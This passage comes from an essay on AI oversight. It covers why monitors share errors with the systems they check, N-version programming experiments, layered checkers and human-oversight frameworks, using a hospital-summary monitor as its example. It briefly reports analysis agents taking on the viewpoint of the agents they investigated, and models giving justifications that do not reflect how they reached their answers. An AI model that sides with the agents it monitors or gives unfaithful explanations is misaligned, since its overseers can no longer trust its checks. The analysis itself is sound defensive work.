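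It is unclear how many mistakes a small guard inherits from a large teacher. Goel and colleagues studied the reverse arrangement, in which models with 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled training examples for models with 7 to 9 billion. The small model got some test questions wrong that the large model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the large model still answered 72% of these questions correctly, so it had not simply copied its teacher. A small guard with a large teacher has less knowledge that could contradict a bad label, so it may copy more mistakes.

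Small size alone does not seem to make a judge independent. In the marking test, similarity had a stronger effect on judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters than on larger ones. The judges were general-purpose models, so a guard trained for one task might behave differently.

Retraining the same base model does not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes two judges trained from the same Qwen model by the same procedure, differing only in the random seed, which controls the randomness in training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average between different models, and the second judge added only 0.11 of an independent vote.

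Developers can reduce inherited error by changing how they make the labels. MiniCheck's developers removed a sentence needed to support a claim from the document, which makes the claim unsupported whatever GPT-4 would have concluded. FaithLens's developers discarded the teacher's wrong verdicts, which also helps but requires correct labels from another source.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method's reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

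In the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without working together (Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million tests, and the results ruled out independent failure at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

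Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment covered only one programming problem, but its result suggests that developers who work separately do not necessarily make independent errors, perhaps because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Different language models can also have trouble with the same problems, and training on similar text may give many of them another reason to make the same errors.

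Correlation between the failures of two layers increases their joint failure rate by the largest factor when both layers are reliable. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million uses. With a correlation of only 0.1, they will fail together about once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times as often. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise call it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of separate layers.

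Engineers still use diverse backups, because identical ones can fail in the same way as the primary system. *Mitigating potential deviations* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov) gives the example of the 2003 North American blackout, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends AI checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor", and conventional software where it can do the check.

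An overseer may share fewer faults with the system it checks if it uses different evidence than if it uses a different model. A language model can misread an order for nifedipine, while a fixed rule can have a wrong dose in its table, so a single error is unlikely to make both fail. But if both rely on a patient's record that omits an allergy, both can miss the allergy, however different their software is.

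### Who checks the checker

If a monitor can fail, something has to check it, and that checker can fail too. METR's investigators ran into this problem when their analysis agents adopted the viewpoint of the agents under investigation.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose making each guard simpler than the system it guards, until the last guard is conventional software that engineers can fully understand. This works for checking a permission or a dose limit. But no simple program can decide whether a message is manipulative, so a person usually makes the final check for that fault.

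There is some evidence that people are more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimated that the human annotators' votes were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, the annotators' majority vote defined the right answers, so any mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

A person assigned to oversee an AI system may be unable to prevent harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework developed from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Someone has to assign this task, train the overseers and give them time. Overseers must be able to recognise when action is necessary and to take it. Otherwise, they are responsible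 for harm they cannot prevent, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

The framework separates three kinds of oversight. In the hospital assistant's case, a pharmacist who corrects one summary provides real-time oversight, an engineer who examines many summaries and changes the system provides systemic oversight, and an officer who enforces regulations and contracts provides compliance oversight. This division is useful because the pharmacist may see only one case of a fault that affects hundreds. Gaube and colleagues also classify oversight by how much it demands of the person, who may take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that they do better together than either would alone.

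### Whether a narrow monitor gives people a real role

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that a way of overseeing narrow tools fails for general-purpose ones. A narrow tool might report the probability that two photographs show the same face. Developers have tested it on that task, so an officer can know how often it is wrong. The officer does not need to repeat the calculation, and adds information the tool lacks, such as that the suspect was in prison on the day in question.

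When a general-purpose model summarises the intelligence on a suspect, it does analysis that the officer would otherwise do. To find an error in the summary, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out. Relins and Birks conclude that careful oversight uses up the time the model was supposed to save, so officers can save that time only by relaxing the oversight. The model can also give a persuasive justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

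The argument is too strong for claims that are quick to check. A nurse can look up one drug in a patient's record much faster than she can write a discharge summary. But the argument applies well to omissions, because noticing that a summary omits an allergy may require reading the whole record.

A narrow monitor can restore some of the division of labour that Relins and Birks describe. It can report that the record does not mention nifedipine, rather than leave a pharmacist to judge whether a two-page summary is sound. The pharmacist can then ask the doctor whether the patient started the drug that morning, which the monitor could not determine. This works only if the hospital has measured the monitor's error rates on its own summaries and the pharmacist has time to check the flags.

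Relins and Birks might reject this solution if the monitor contains a language model. They would treat any system as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs even one step in it. By that test, Chung and colleagues' checker is general-purpose, although it returns only three labels. The rule seems too broad here, because a hospital can measure how often those labels are right, which is one of the main advantages that Relins and Birks claim for narrow tools. Their concern still has some force, because a measured error rate can go out of date, for example when the monitor has to check answers from a stronger model.

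If the monitor writes a paragraph to justify its verdict, the pharmacist again has to judge fluent prose from a language model. A label with a link to the relevant part of the record gives her something to check directly. If the monitor finds nothing, it could list the parts of the record it searched.

Flags involve people only when the monitor detects a fault. When it misses one, clinicians may even trust the faulty summary more than they would have if nothing had checked it.

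Anyone reviewing a sample of the summaries the monitor passed should therefore compare each one with the record and, where possible, with the doctor's account, without relying on the monitor's verdict. Otherwise the reviewer may repeat the monitor's mistake.
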